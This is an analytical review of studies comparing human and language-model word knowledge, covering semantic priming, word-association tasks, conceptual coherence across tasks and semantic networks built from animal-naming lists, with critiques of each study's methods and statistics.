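Digutsch and Kosinski took the list to confirm that synonyms and antonyms activate each other more in GPT-3, and phrases more in people. But priming is the difference between the response times to the same target after unrelated and related primes, and they don't describe subtracting one from the other. Their human score is the response time after one prime, so it depends heavily on how hard the target is to recognise. People recognise short, common words quickly after almost any prime. In the ten pairs where GPT-3 scored higher, the targets average 8.7 letters and include *characteristic* twice. In the ten where people scored higher, they average 4.2 letters and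 include *go*, *yes* and *top*.

The list misleadingly gives *England* and *Britain* as an example of weak human activation, because people are generally slow to respond to *Britain*. In the response times used for the LWOW test, *England* primes *Britain* very strongly, with an effect of 1.46 standard deviations, many times the project's average of between 0.10 and 0.21.

The same flaw affects the comparison of types. If synonym pairs tend to have longer or rarer targets than phrases do, people's scores for synonyms will be too low, however strong the priming is. These analyses therefore don't test the claim that people depend less on similarity than GPT-3 does.

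Newer data that compare response times after related and unrelated primes hint that relatedness primes people more than similarity of meaning does. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (the SPAML dataset) lists *Romeo*–*Juliet*, *golden*–*silver*, *mental*–*emotional* and *blind*–*deaf* among the pairs with the most priming. The pairs whose related prime slowed people down include the near-synonyms *rescue*–*save*, *fashionable*–*elegant* and *position*–*status*. But these are a few extreme cases from about 1,000 pairs per language, and chance plays a large part in which pairs end up at the extremes.

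### Embeddings or probabilities

The fourth analysis compared embedding models. Digutsch and Kosinski averaged the scores for antonyms, synonyms and categories, and separately averaged those for the two kinds of phrase. For text-embedding-ada-002, the figures in the earlier table give averages of about 64 and 30. They made the same comparison for four older GPT-3 embedding models and for older language models, including XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT. Similarity outweighed association more strongly in newer and more complex models.

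This trend may come from the models' purpose. Digutsch and Kosinski describe text-embedding-ada-002 as "aimed at capturing words' similarity", and the names of the four older GPT-3 models all begin with *text-similarity*. A model built to place similar texts close together should score synonyms above phrases, regardless of what the text-generating GPT-3 has learned. XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT were trained to fill in missing words, which does not require similar words to have high cosines. The models' age, size and purpose all change together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

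The main alternative is to measure how much a prime raises the probability of the target. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, did this with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words. Related primes raised the target's probability, but the effect shrank as the rest of the sentence gave more information about the missing word.

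Digutsch and Kosinski rejected this method because lexical decision tasks don't use sentences, and because even punctuation changes the result. In GPT-3, the log probability of *race* after *car* was −10.27 with a space between the words, −9.29 with a comma and −6.52 with a hyphen. If these are natural logarithms, *race* is about 42 times as probable after the hyphen as after the space.

Their objection is reasonable, but the result probably depends on the choice of method. A model that predicts text learns that *top* often follows *mountain* and that *klutz* seldom comes straight after *clumsy*. If priming were measured by probabilities, GPT-3 might well show more of it for phrases than for synonyms. It is therefore safer to read the finding as a description of one embedding model's cosines than of how GPT-3's lexicon is organised.

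Probabilities can also be hard to obtain. Colombi and Strapparava (2025), in *Semantic Priming in GPT*, tested GPT-4o mini on 250 targets from *The semantic priming project*. They wrote a sentence with a gap for each target and put a related or unrelated prime in front. For the target *above*, the sentence was "The Ferrari finished six places … the Mercedes", and the primes were *below* (related) and *postage* (unrelated). They requested only the 15 most probable alternatives to the model's answer, and could not recover the target's probability in 201 of the 500 trials.

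When Colombi and Strapparava used only the complete cases, related primes raised the target's probability. When they filled the gaps with statistical estimates, the difference was no longer reliable (*p* = .088). Neither approach suits these data, because a value was probably missing when the target was too improbable to make the list. Estimates based on the remaining values would then be too high, and leaving out the incomplete trials would remove those where the target was least probable. Counting how often the target made the list after each kind of prime would avoid both problems.

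A model's training may also matter. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) studied repetition priming, the benefit of having seen a word before, in 40 people and in base and instruction-tuned models. People always benefited from repetition, but some instruction-tuned models showed the opposite effect.

*Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026) calculated association in ten ways and related it to reading times and brain responses for Dutch texts. The estimated effect depended on the embedding model, and only embeddings designed for whole sentences showed a reliable effect on both measures beyond that of each word's predictability.

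### Do newer embeddings predict human priming?

A model's embeddings can also help predict human response times, whether or not the model's lexicon resembles a person's. Newer embeddings have not always predicted them better. *Integrating language model embeddings into the ACT-R cognitive modeling framework* (Meghdadi, Duff and Demberg, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that BERT's cosines predict the response times in *The semantic priming project*, but less well than the cosines of Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed embedding.

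Meghdadi and colleagues put cosines from both methods into ACT-R, a computer model of human memory. In ACT-R, a word's activation is the sum of three parts:

activation = base level + activation from the prime + random noise.

The base level is higher for words that people use often or have used recently. The activation from the prime depends on how strongly the two words are associated. The standard version calculates the strength of that association from features that researchers enter by hand. If *snow* and *ski* share the feature *winter*, the strength is *S* − log(*n*), where *S* is a constant and *n* is the number of words with that feature. Log(*n*) is 0.69 for two words and 2.30 for ten, so a prime with many related words gives less activation to each.

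Meghdadi and colleagues replaced the features with cosines, and the version that best matched human response times kept an approximation of this penalty. The model has a separate term for word frequency, so it can be used to tell whether a response is slow because of the word's frequency or because priming is weak. The human scores in the GPT-3 study could not be used this way.

*LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times* (Kinney, 2025) uses networks instead of embeddings. Kinney asked two of Google's older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to list the relations among 4,988 words from the priming project, and built 32 networks under different settings. Across 423,889 trials, a shorter path from prime to target predicted a faster human response in all 32 networks.

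Networks from Flash, the smaller model, were denser and predicted response times better, even though about a quarter of the links it generated involved words not on the list. However, Kinney did not control for the target's length or frequency. A common word may have short paths to most other words, and people recognise common words quickly, so path length could predict response times even without priming.

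### Tests with the SPAML data

A stricter test is whether embeddings predict how much priming each pair of words produces. *The (un)reliability of item-level semantic priming effects* (2018) notes that researchers have tried many predictors, including association strength and how often two words occur together. But earlier data on individual pairs were noisy. If researchers split the responses in half and calculate each pair's priming separately in each half, the agreement between the two sets of estimates measures their reliability. Even a perfect predictor of the true effects could correlate with the measured ones only up to the square root of this reliability.

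| Data | Reliability for individual pairs | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *The semantic priming project*, lowest estimate | .04 | .20 |
| *The semantic priming project*, higher estimate | .33 | .57 |
| SPAML | .56 | .75 |

SPAML is therefore a much better basis for this test. Participants judged every string as it appeared, including the primes, which made the pairs less obvious. Priming averaged 31 milliseconds across all the languages, or 0.12 in standardised units. In English, the standardised effect was 0.09.

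The choice of pairs complicates any test of embeddings, though. The SPAML researchers selected related words by their cosines in models built with fastText, an extension of Word2Vec. These models were usually trained on film and television subtitles. For each word, the researchers considered only the five nearest neighbours. Pairs that prime people strongly but lie far apart in fastText are therefore missing, and these are the pairs most likely to count against embeddings. But using only close neighbours also narrows the range of cosines, which makes it harder for fastText to predict differences between pairs.

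The most direct test of recent embeddings on these data is a bachelor's thesis, *Predicting Human Semantic Priming Using Multilingual Large Language Models* (Rojewska, 2026), which predicted priming in English and Polish while controlling for word length and frequency. The best single predictor was fastText, whose simpler vectors were used to choose the word pairs. OpenAI's more recent text-embedding-3-large came second. Both worked better in English. GPT-4o mini's ratings of association and shared features predicted little.

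In *Semantic Priming*, another bachelor's thesis, Ulusal (2025) found that fastText cosines predicted English SPAML priming better than overlap between the features people list for each word. Ulusal calls these cosines "LLM-based", although fastText is not a large language model. Association strength from SWOW did not significantly predict priming, the opposite of what one would expect if association mattered more to people than similarity did.

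In *The semantic priming project*, by contrast, association did matter. When the target started 200 milliseconds after the prime did, priming was 0.21 standard deviations for first associates and 0.14 for other associates. Participants may have guessed the target from the prime, which SPAML's task discourages, and people's guesses are likely to be strong associates. Digutsch and Kosinski mention such guessing as a possible distortion in their own comparison. But guessing takes time, so the advantage of first associates should have grown when the interval was 1,200 milliseconds, and it did not (0.16 against 0.10). SPAML's researchers chose word pairs for their similar contexts, not for the strength of their association, and this is at least as likely to explain the difference between the studies.

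## Whether the same structure appears in every task

If word associations, similarity judgements and response times all draw on one mental lexicon, all three should give roughly the same picture of how it is organised. Most studies so far used one task at a time, so they cannot show whether this is true of people or models.

Two studies varied the task. In *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, Song, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave five association tasks to 14 systems and concluded that none was human-like on all five. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used three methods to estimate how people and models organise the same 30 concepts. The three estimates agreed closely for people but less closely for GPT-3.

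### Five association tasks

Song and colleagues compared three generations of models. The oldest, Word2Vec, fastText and GloVe (a similar method from 2014), produce **static embeddings**, which do not change with context. The next generation, BERT, GPT-2 and T5, produces embeddings that do change with context. The newest models were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 (version 0324) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (22 billion active parameters), all now well behind the best models.

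| Task | What the system sees | Correct answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | *accept*, with the options *receive*, *love* and *souls* | *receive*, the most common human response | 11,431 |
| Open vocabulary | *achievement*, with no options | *success*, the most common human response | 11,431 |
| Reverse association | *plane, fresh, water, breathe, force* | *air*, the cue to which people gave these responses | 3,650 |
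| Triads | *banana, cherry, pineapple* | *banana* and *pineapple*, the pair that 65% of people found most related | 200 |
| Remote triads | *fence, mask, salt* | *fence* and *mask*, the choice of 80% of people | 100 |

The first two tasks use items from *FAST* (Evert and Lapesa, 2021), which come from the South Florida norms and an older British collection. In the multiple-choice example, only one or two people gave *love* as a response to *accept*, and *souls* is a common response to another cue. Where possible, the options are about equally common in text, so a system cannot score well just by picking the most common word.

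For the static embeddings and the older models, Song and colleagues chose the answer with the highest cosine. In the open-vocabulary task, they ranked 101,607 words by their closeness to the cue. In reverse association, they averaged the embeddings of the five words and chose the word nearest the average. They prompted the three newest models instead, and in the two tasks without options, they asked for 30 words in order of strength. In those two tasks, an answer counted as correct only if it came first.

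| Task | Chance | Best static embedding | Best older model | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33% | 83.3% | 71.3% | 86.8% | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| Open vocabulary | near 0% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 35.6% | 32.4% |
| Reverse association | near 0% | 24.1% | 14.1% | 35.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Triads | 33% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| Remote triads | 33% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 63.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |

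The prompted models did best at retrieving words, and static embeddings did best at pairing words. FastText was the best static method on every task except open vocabulary, where GloVe was slightly ahead. Most multiple-choice mistakes were reasonable. For example, GPT-4.1 chose a weak associate like *love* 1,408 times and an unrelated word like *souls* 80 times.

Reverse association is hard for every system. According to Evert and Lapesa, the winner of a 2014 competition on this task reached 35%, using statistics about which words occur together. GPT-4.1 did no better on a similar set of items, although it had no special preparation for the task.

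### What a person would score

Song and colleagues do not report how well people do on these tasks, so there is no measured standard for "human-like". A perfect score would not be human-like, because the correct answer is the one most people chose, and any one person will sometimes choose differently.

The paper gives the human choices for four triads. The share of people who chose the most popular pair was 65%, 48%, 80% and 43%, or 59% on average, so a typical person would agree with the most popular choice about 59% of the time on those four. Four triads are too few to generalise from, but if they are representative, fastText and GPT-4.1 agree with the most popular choice more often than a typical person does.

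A similar limit applies to the open-vocabulary task. By the earlier rough estimate, two people give the same first response to a SWOW cue about 10% of the time. If a share *p* of people give the most common response, two people will both give it with probability *p*², which cannot exceed the probability that they give the same response. The average *p* is therefore at most √0.10, or about 32%, and a typical person would score no higher. The prompted models scored between 30% and 36%. People may agree more in the older norms that Evert and Lapesa used, so this comparison is approximate.

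### Similarity, relatedness and retrieval

Song and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difference between similarity and relatedness. In their view, the multiple-choice and open-vocabulary tasks mainly test similarity, triads test relatedness, and reverse association tests both. If so, prompted models are better at similarity, and static embeddings are better at relatedness.

The tasks do not fall into clearly separate groups. *Neck* is the correct answer to *giraffe* in Evert and Lapesa's data, but the two are not similar. *Banana*, *cherry* and *pineapple* are all fruits, so choosing a pair from them depends at least partly on judging similarity.

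A simpler explanation is that prompted models are better at producing a word when they aren't given options to choose from. In the multiple-choice task, which uses the same cues and correct answers as the open-vocabulary task, their advantage nearly disappears, and fastText beats Qwen3.

The long list of candidates also put embeddings at a disadvantage. Evert and Lapesa's own version of the open-vocabulary task had only 1,197 or 1,633 candidates, all of them common human responses. A list of 101,607 words probably includes forms such as *accepts* and *accepted*. Their embeddings are close to that of *accept*, but people seldom give them as responses.

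### Cosines against prompts

The study's main weakness is that the method of measurement changes along with the model. A cosine compares two lists of numbers without any instructions, while a prompt specifies what kind of answer the model should give. If GPT-4.1 does better than BERT, the reason could be the model, the method or both, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

The choice of prompt alone changes the result. Song and colleagues also tried longer prompts with three worked examples.

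| Task and prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triads, short prompt | 62.0% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Triads, with examples | 67.5% | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| Remote triads, short prompt | 63.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Remote triads, with examples | 68.0% | 60.0% | 43.0% |

When the prompt included examples, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the best static embedding on triads (75% against 69%), and GPT-4.1 did so on remote triads (68% against 66%, a difference of two items). Static embeddings were therefore best at pairing words only when the models were given the short prompt. That prompt asked for a ranking in letters, such as "AB", "BC" and "AC", and the examples may have helped the models follow this format more than recognize the associations.

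Other settings mattered less. Varying the temperature between 0.01, 0.5 and 1 changed no model's score on a whole task by more than 5.5 percentage points. Letting Qwen3 reason before it answered raised its score on remote triads from 38% to 45% but lowered its score on the open-vocabulary task from 32.5% to 28.5%.

Cosines may also underestimate what the older models encode about word meanings. As Schiekiera and colleagues explain, embeddings in such models tend to point in similar directions, so even unrelated words can have high cosines. Schiekiera and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average embedding from each word's embedding, while Song and colleagues used the embeddings unchanged. Song and colleagues also took embeddings only from the model's last layer, although earlier layers may represent word meanings better.

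Using both methods on the same model can separate the effect of the method from that of the model. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) did this with 32 language models, using a task in which the choice is which of two words is more similar to a third. It compared people's majority choices with the models' cosines and, for instruction-tuned models, also with their prompted answers. The prompted answers matched people as well as the cosines did only in the largest models tested. For smaller models, a poor answer to a prompt may therefore be weak evidence of how the model represents the words.

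### Associations that are stronger in one direction

Many word associations are stronger in one direction than the other. *A Human Word Association based model for topic detection in social networks* (2023) reports that in human norms, 69% of people answered *canary* with *bird*, but only 6% answered *bird* with *canary*. Cosine similarity cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

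*Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) measures asymmetry with the logarithm of a ratio,

log ( P(*b*|*a*) / P(*a*|*b*) ),

where P(*b*|*a*) is the probability of response *b* to cue *a*. For *canary* and *bird* the ratio is 0.69/0.06, or 11.5. If the two directions are equally strong, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which is the only result that a cosine could give.

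Ranking words by cosine recovers some of the asymmetry. Suppose the cosine between *canary* and *bird* is 0.7, and no other word is that close to *canary*, so *bird* ranks first for *canary*. If 20 words, such as *wing* and *nest*, are closer to *bird* than *canary* is, *canary* ranks only 21st for *bird*.

Symmetry matters less in the five-task study than it might seem to, because the first three tasks only involve ranking possible answers to a given question, and triads have no direction. It would matter much more in a test that measured the strength of each association.

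Cosines have another limitation. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017) note in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* that cognitive scientists have long criticised the idea that similarity works like distance in space. For instance, *asteroid* is strongly associated with *belt*, and *belt* with *buckle*, but *asteroid* and *buckle* are barely related. If the embeddings in each associated pair are 30 degrees apart, those of *asteroid* and *buckle* can be at most 60 degrees apart, so their cosine must be at least 0.5.

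Some methods avoid the symmetry. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) trains a program to recognise words from their embeddings and measures how often it mistakes one word for another. The program may mistake *canary* for *bird* more often than *bird* for *canary*. Prompting a model with each word in turn can also give different results in the two directions.

### Three maps of thirty concepts

Suresh and colleagues asked whether several tasks give the same picture of one person's or model's concepts, which is a different question from whether a model matches people on each task. Their 30 concepts were 15 tools, such as *hammer* and *anvil*, and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as *cobra* and *toad*. The human data came from three tasks:

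- In an earlier Belgian study, 1,003 Dutch speakers listed features of objects and animals. Four raters then judged whether each feature was true of each concept. Concepts with many features in common count as similar.
- In the United States, 18 online workers answered 200 triad questions each, choosing which of two words was more similar in meaning to a third.
- Ten online workers rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs from 1 to 7.

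The researchers turned the results of each task into a map, with each concept as a point in three-dimensional space and similar concepts close together. To compare two maps, they rotated, flipped and resized one to fit the other as well as possible. The measure of agreement is

1 − (squared distance left after fitting) / (total squared distance from the centre),

which is 1 if the maps have exactly the same shape.

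They then gave the tasks to GPT-3. It listed features of each concept five times, producing 580 different features, and answered yes or no for all 17,400 concept-feature combinations. It also answered the same triad questions as the human participants and rated all 435 pairs. The paper labels the main results only "GPT-3", though its sample answers come from two versions, davinci-002 and davinci-003.

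| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triads | .96 | .72 |
| Features and pair ratings | .84 | below .50 |
| Triads and pair ratings | .72 | below .50 |

The human maps agreed with each other more than GPT-3's maps did, even though the participants spoke different languages and took part about two decades apart. But the human maps that agreed least, from triads and ratings, agreed only as well as the GPT-3 maps that agreed most, from features and triads.

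Two of GPT-3's three maps were also close to the human ones.

| GPT-3's map | Human features | Human triads | Human pair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | .89 | .78 | .89 |
| Triads | .82 | .80 | .69 |
| Pair ratings | .32 | .14 | .51 |

GPT-3's feature map agreed better with every human map than with GPT-3's own triad map. This is more consistent with both tasks reflecting a roughly human-like structure, each distorting it differently, than with GPT-3 having two unrelated ways of organising the concepts. Most of the inconsistency comes from the pair ratings, which did not match any of the other maps well.

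Suresh and colleagues also gave triad and pair-rating tasks to two of Google's models, Flan-T5 XXL and Flan-UL2. Both judged a shovel to be more similar to an alligator than to a spanner, and Flan-T5 XXL's pair ratings did not separate animals from tools. These answers suggest that the models could not do the tasks properly, which would make their results inconsistent regardless of what they had learned about the words. Asking models to reason step by step brought their maps closer to the human ones, but made only some models' maps more consistent across tasks.

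### How strong the evidence is

The test is fairly easy to pass with these concepts, although GPT-3's pair ratings failed it. Of the 435 pairs, 225 combine a tool with an animal, so two maps that both separate tools from animals will agree well even if they arrange the concepts differently within each group. Suresh and colleagues note that most of the human maps showed little structure within the groups. High agreement among people is therefore weak evidence that they share a detailed structure.

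The human maps also combine answers from many people, none of whom did all three tasks. Averaging removes individual quirks and careless answers, so the results show that a group's answers are consistent across tasks, but not that one person's would be. GPT-3's triads and ratings came from a single system, and there is no sign that the researchers averaged repeated ratings.

Random variation alone probably does not explain GPT-3's poor ratings. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) asked models to rate 766 words five times with identical prompts. The repeated ratings correlated at .80 for GPT-3.5 and .87 for GPT-4.1. If GPT-3's pair ratings were as reliable as GPT-3.5's word ratings, noise would still allow a correlation of .80 with a perfectly measured map, well above what GPT-3 achieved.

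### Results from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated all three tasks on a model from 2025 or 2026, but several studies have tested parts of the design. Models have improved considerably at pair ratings, GPT-3's weakest task. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked models and people how related pairs of objects are. The correlation with human ratings was .46 for GPT-3.5, .70 for GPT-4 and .74 for GPT-4o, compared with .64 for GloVe cosine similarities. Repeating the 2023 study with a newer model would therefore probably show more agreement between tasks, at least for pair ratings.

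*AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) tested several language models and prompts against human judgements of whether a feature is true of a concept, using 10,000 concept-feature pairs. It then used the best method to judge about 6.5 million pairs. These data could be used to test consistency with far more than 30 concepts.

Members of the same research group later used triads to test 77 open models (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*). They collected 35,000 judgements about 128 objects from each model and compared the resulting maps with one based on 4.7 million human judgements. Instruction tuning predicted agreement with people better than any other factor, including every measure of model size. The result was similar for 213 words about emotions.

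This does not necessarily contradict the evidence that tuning makes free associations less varied and less human-like. A triad question has only two possible answers, so low variety matters little, and a base model may fail only because it does not follow the instructions. Both effects could occur in the same model, which is another reason not to judge its lexicon from one task.

Some of the open models agreed with people better than OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.4 did, and fastText, a static embedding model, did notably well too. Static embeddings also performed well on triads in the study by Song and colleagues, which used different words and human data. Neither result shows whether GPT-5.4 would be consistent across tasks.

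### One lexicon or several

Psychologists infer a single lexicon partly because different tasks give evidence of the same structure. Suresh and colleagues argue that human behaviour relies on a conceptual "core" that changes little from task to task. A language model recalculates its representation of a word from the surrounding text, so it may have no such core and may organise words differently for each prompt.

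The blog post *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs* suggests that people's core comes from seeing and handling things, which models cannot do, and notes that all 30 concepts were concrete. If this explanation is right, people's answers should be less consistent across tasks for abstract words such as *justice*, and the gap between people and models should shrink. Testing the first prediction would require only the human half of the experiment.

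There is also evidence that models represent concepts consistently. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) showed Llama 3 70B different sets of examples, then gave it descriptions and asked for the words they described. The paper reports a conceptual structure that did not depend on which examples the model saw. Models with structures closer to Llama's also did better on other language tasks. However, using different examples within one task is a much smaller change than moving from triads to ratings.

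Schiekiera and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether inconsistent answers imply separate lexicons, because they could examine the models' internals. They gave eight models a free-association task and a forced-choice task, in which each model picked the two nouns most related to a cue from a set of 16. Each cue appeared in 313 forced-choice questions, enough to cover every other noun in the 5,000-word list.

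For each task, the researchers used the answers to calculate how similar each pair of cues was. They correlated these similarities with the cosines of the model's embeddings. The average correlation was .43 for forced choice but only .18 for free association.

Two tasks can therefore give quite different pictures of the same model. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to sparse data in free association, where most pairs of cues share too few responses to show much about how similar the cues are. The results for close neighbours support this. When the researchers compared each word's five nearest neighbours in the embeddings with its five nearest in the answers, the overlap was 20% for forced choice and 18% for free association. With 200 neighbours, the overlap for forced choice rose to 29%, while the overlap for free association was highest with five. Free association identifies a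 word's closest neighbours about as well as forced choice does, but it reveals much less about how the word relates to the rest of the vocabulary.

As Suresh and colleagues argued, the embeddings also depend on context. The correlation for forced choice was .46 with embeddings taken from a task prompt and .35 with embeddings averaged over 50 ordinary sentences. A model's parameters stay the same in every task, but it has no single set of embeddings that could be called its lexicon.

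Inconsistent answers are therefore weak evidence against a single underlying structure unless researchers know how much each task distorts it. To find out, they could give all three of Suresh and colleagues' tasks to the same people twice, and do the same with several current models. Repeating the tasks would show how consistent each task's results are, and the individual results would show whether one person is as consistent across tasks as the averages of different groups suggest.

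## Networks built from lists of animals

When people list animals, the words they name close together are probably linked in their lexicons, so researchers can use the lists to build networks. Networks built from free associations were more clustered for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B than for people. But in *The fluency-based semantic network of LLMs differs from humans*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared networks built from animal lists and found that the models' networks were less clustered than the human one, with longer paths and higher modularity. Later studies agree only in part, and list length, network size and the rule for drawing links could explain many of the differences.

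### From lists to links

The simplest rule links two words if anyone named one straight after the other. The list *cat, lion, giraffe, zebra* gives three links: cat–lion, lion–giraffe and giraffe–zebra. Some researchers also link words two places apart, as Zemla (2022) explains in *Knowledge Representations Derived From Semantic Fluency Data*. That adds cat–giraffe and lion–zebra.

The choice of rule has a large effect on clustering. The first and simplest rule turns the list into a chain, in which no word's neighbours are linked to each other, so the clustering coefficient is 0. Adding the two extra links raises it to 0.83. Under the simplest rule, any single list without repeats forms a chain, and clustering appears only when researchers combine lists that order the words differently.

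Some neighbours in a list are unrelated. A person who runs out of farm animals may jump from *cow* to *whale*. Researchers therefore often keep a link only if it occurs in several lists, or more often than chance would predict. Suppose 30 people each list 20 animals, and all of them include *cat* and *dog*. If the order were random, the two words would be side by side in about three lists. Finding them side by side in 15 would be good evidence of a link. *Structural differences in the semantic networks of younger and older adults* used both filters, removing links that occurred only once or no more often than chance.

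Another method ignores the order of each list and compares words by which people named them. If 20 people name *cat*, 5 name *lion* and 4 name both, the cosine similarity of the two words is 4 / √(20 × 5) = 0.4. A filter then keeps the strongest similarities as links.

None of these rules is standard. In *SNAFU*, a paper on software for analysing such lists, Zemla, Cao and colleagues (2020) warn that researchers may be tempted to pick the method that gives the result they want. Zemla reviews studies of whether Alzheimer's disease changes how people organise words, but their methods differ too much to combine the results in one statistical analysis.

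### Thirty people and thirty occupations

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, all now far behind the best models. The human lists came from 30 people in the dataset published with SNAFU. The researchers had each model play 30 occupations, such as police officer, teacher and doctor, to imitate 30 different people.

Some models named more animals in total than people did and others named fewer, but people named a larger number of different animals. The models' networks had longer paths, lower clustering and higher modularity than people's, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as signs of "poor associative ability and creativity".

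The role-playing is a weak substitute for a group of people. A police officer and a teacher probably know mostly the same animals, and the earlier studies of colour and word associations suggest that short descriptions of people add little variety to a model's answers. The 30 lists from each model are therefore more like 30 samples from one system than lists from 30 people. Rofes, van Dijk and Zemla (2026), in *Subcategory vs category fluency*, point out that Wang and colleagues produced some of the lists at the maximum temperature, which may make them too random to resemble human behaviour.

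A newer paper, *Lexical organization in humans and large language models*, compared ChatGPT 5.2 with native speakers and advanced learners of Spanish, and its results only partly agree with those of Wang and colleagues. The model again had longer paths and higher modularity, and its lists were more alike than people's. But the networks of all three groups showed coherent local clustering. The two human groups had very similar networks, even though they had learned Spanish in different ways.

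### GPT-5 and literacy

Most comparisons use well-educated people as the human standard, but *Does GPT-5 dream of (il)literate minds?* (Cınar, Robinson and Gedik, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 24 illiterate and 20 literate Turkish adults. The illiterate participants had been taking literacy courses for an average of nine and a half months. Everyone had one minute per category to name animals, fruits and household objects.

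GPT-5 did the task in Turkish, using ChatGPT's voice mode. In each of 20 sessions, it played one of the literate participants, with that person's age and education. The researchers counted only the words it spoke within the minute. In a pilot, they had also asked it to play the illiterate participants, but this made no meaningful difference, which also suggests that such role-playing has little effect.

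The researchers built the networks from the order of the words in each list, pooling the lists for each group and category.

| Category | Group | Words per list | Average path | Clustering | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Illiterate | 13.8 | 3.53 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| | Literate | 25.0 | 4.07 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| | GPT-5 | 60.0 | 4.05 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Fruits | Illiterate | 9.9 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
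| | Literate | 14.9 | 3.51 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| | GPT-5 | 39.8 | 4.52 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Household objects | Illiterate | 15.3 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| | Literate | 23.6 | 4.76 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| | GPT-5 | 49.0 | 5.04 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Cınar and colleagues see a progression from illiterate people through literate people to GPT-5, which they describe as "hyper-literate". In their account, reading and schooling spread words over more categories and loosen the links between close neighbours. A model trained only on text is the extreme case, with the longest paths, the weakest clustering and the highest modularity.

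Only the claim about modularity holds in all three categories. GPT-5's average path for animals was slightly shorter than literate people's. If anything, literate people had the weakest clustering. GPT-5's was higher than theirs for animals and household objects, and only 0.01 lower for fruits.

Cınar and colleagues also rank the groups by how close their networks come to small-world structure, with illiterate people first and GPT-5 last. But the ranking uses raw values, without comparing each network with random networks of the same size and density, even though the groups' networks differ greatly in size.

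### Longer lists and larger networks

GPT-5 produced about two and a half times as many words as literate people. It averaged one animal per second, with no sign of the pauses people need to think of the next word. Voice mode limited its speaking speed but did not make finding words any harder.

Larger networks tend to have longer paths even if nothing else about their organisation changes. In a random network of *N* words with *k* links each on average,

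average path ≈ ln *N* / ln *k*, and clustering ≈ *k* / *N*.

With four links per word, a network of 50 words has an average path of about 2.8 steps and clustering of 0.08, while a network of 200 words has an average path of about 3.8 steps and clustering of 0.02. A larger network of this kind is also usually easier to divide into groups, so its modularity is higher. Van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010) warn in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* that directly comparing networks that differ in size or number of links can therefore give spurious results.

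The differences can be large in human data. Rofes and colleagues asked 48 young Dutch adults to list members of three broad categories and of a narrower category related to each. The researchers linked two words if participants named them within two places of each other more often than chance would predict.

| Category | Different words | Average path | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 62 | 2.43 | 0.20 |
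| Farm animals | 64 | 2.36 | 0.14 |
| Bike parts | 90 | 2.79 | 0.04 |
| Transport | 125 | 2.87 | 0.04 |
| Animals | 213 | 5.17 | 0.13 |
| Foods | 278 | 7.43 | 0.10 |

The same people doing the same task had an average path of 2.4 steps for fruits and 7.4 for foods. The largest difference in average path between GPT-5 and literate people was one step, for fruits, and GPT-5 named 2.7 times as many fruits per list. The Dutch categories differ in more than size, and many words had no links, so the averages cover only pairs connected by a path. Even so, a difference of one step between networks of such different sizes is weak evidence that GPT-5 organises fruits differently.

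The same problem affects the comparison between the two human groups. Illiterate people named the fewest words and had the shortest paths in every category.

Longer lists could also shorten the paths in a network. Twenty lists of 60 animals contain 1,180 pairs of neighbours, compared with 480 in 20 lists of 25. If GPT-5's additional pairs linked the same animals in more ways, its paths would be shorter. This may be why its average path for animals was no longer than that of literate people, even though it named far more animals. The lists are public, so researchers could check this by rebuilding GPT-5's networks from only the first 25 animals or 15 fruits in each list.

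### The simulated participants

The statistical tests on these networks are not informative either. Each group had one network per category, so there were no values for individual participants. Cınar and colleagues generated such values at random from each group's mean and standard deviation.

The results they report match standard deviations calculated across the three categories. For modularity, GPT-5's three values have a mean of 0.503 and a standard deviation of 0.064, and literate people's have a mean of 0.383 and a standard deviation of 0.093. Treating these as measurements of 20 participants per group gives

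*t* = (0.503 − 0.383) / √(0.064²/20 + 0.093²/20) = 4.75,

which is the size of the effect in the study. With the three values per group that actually exist, *t* would be only 1.84. The test therefore treats differences between fruits, animals and household objects as if they were differences between people, and then acts as if there were many more measurements than there are.

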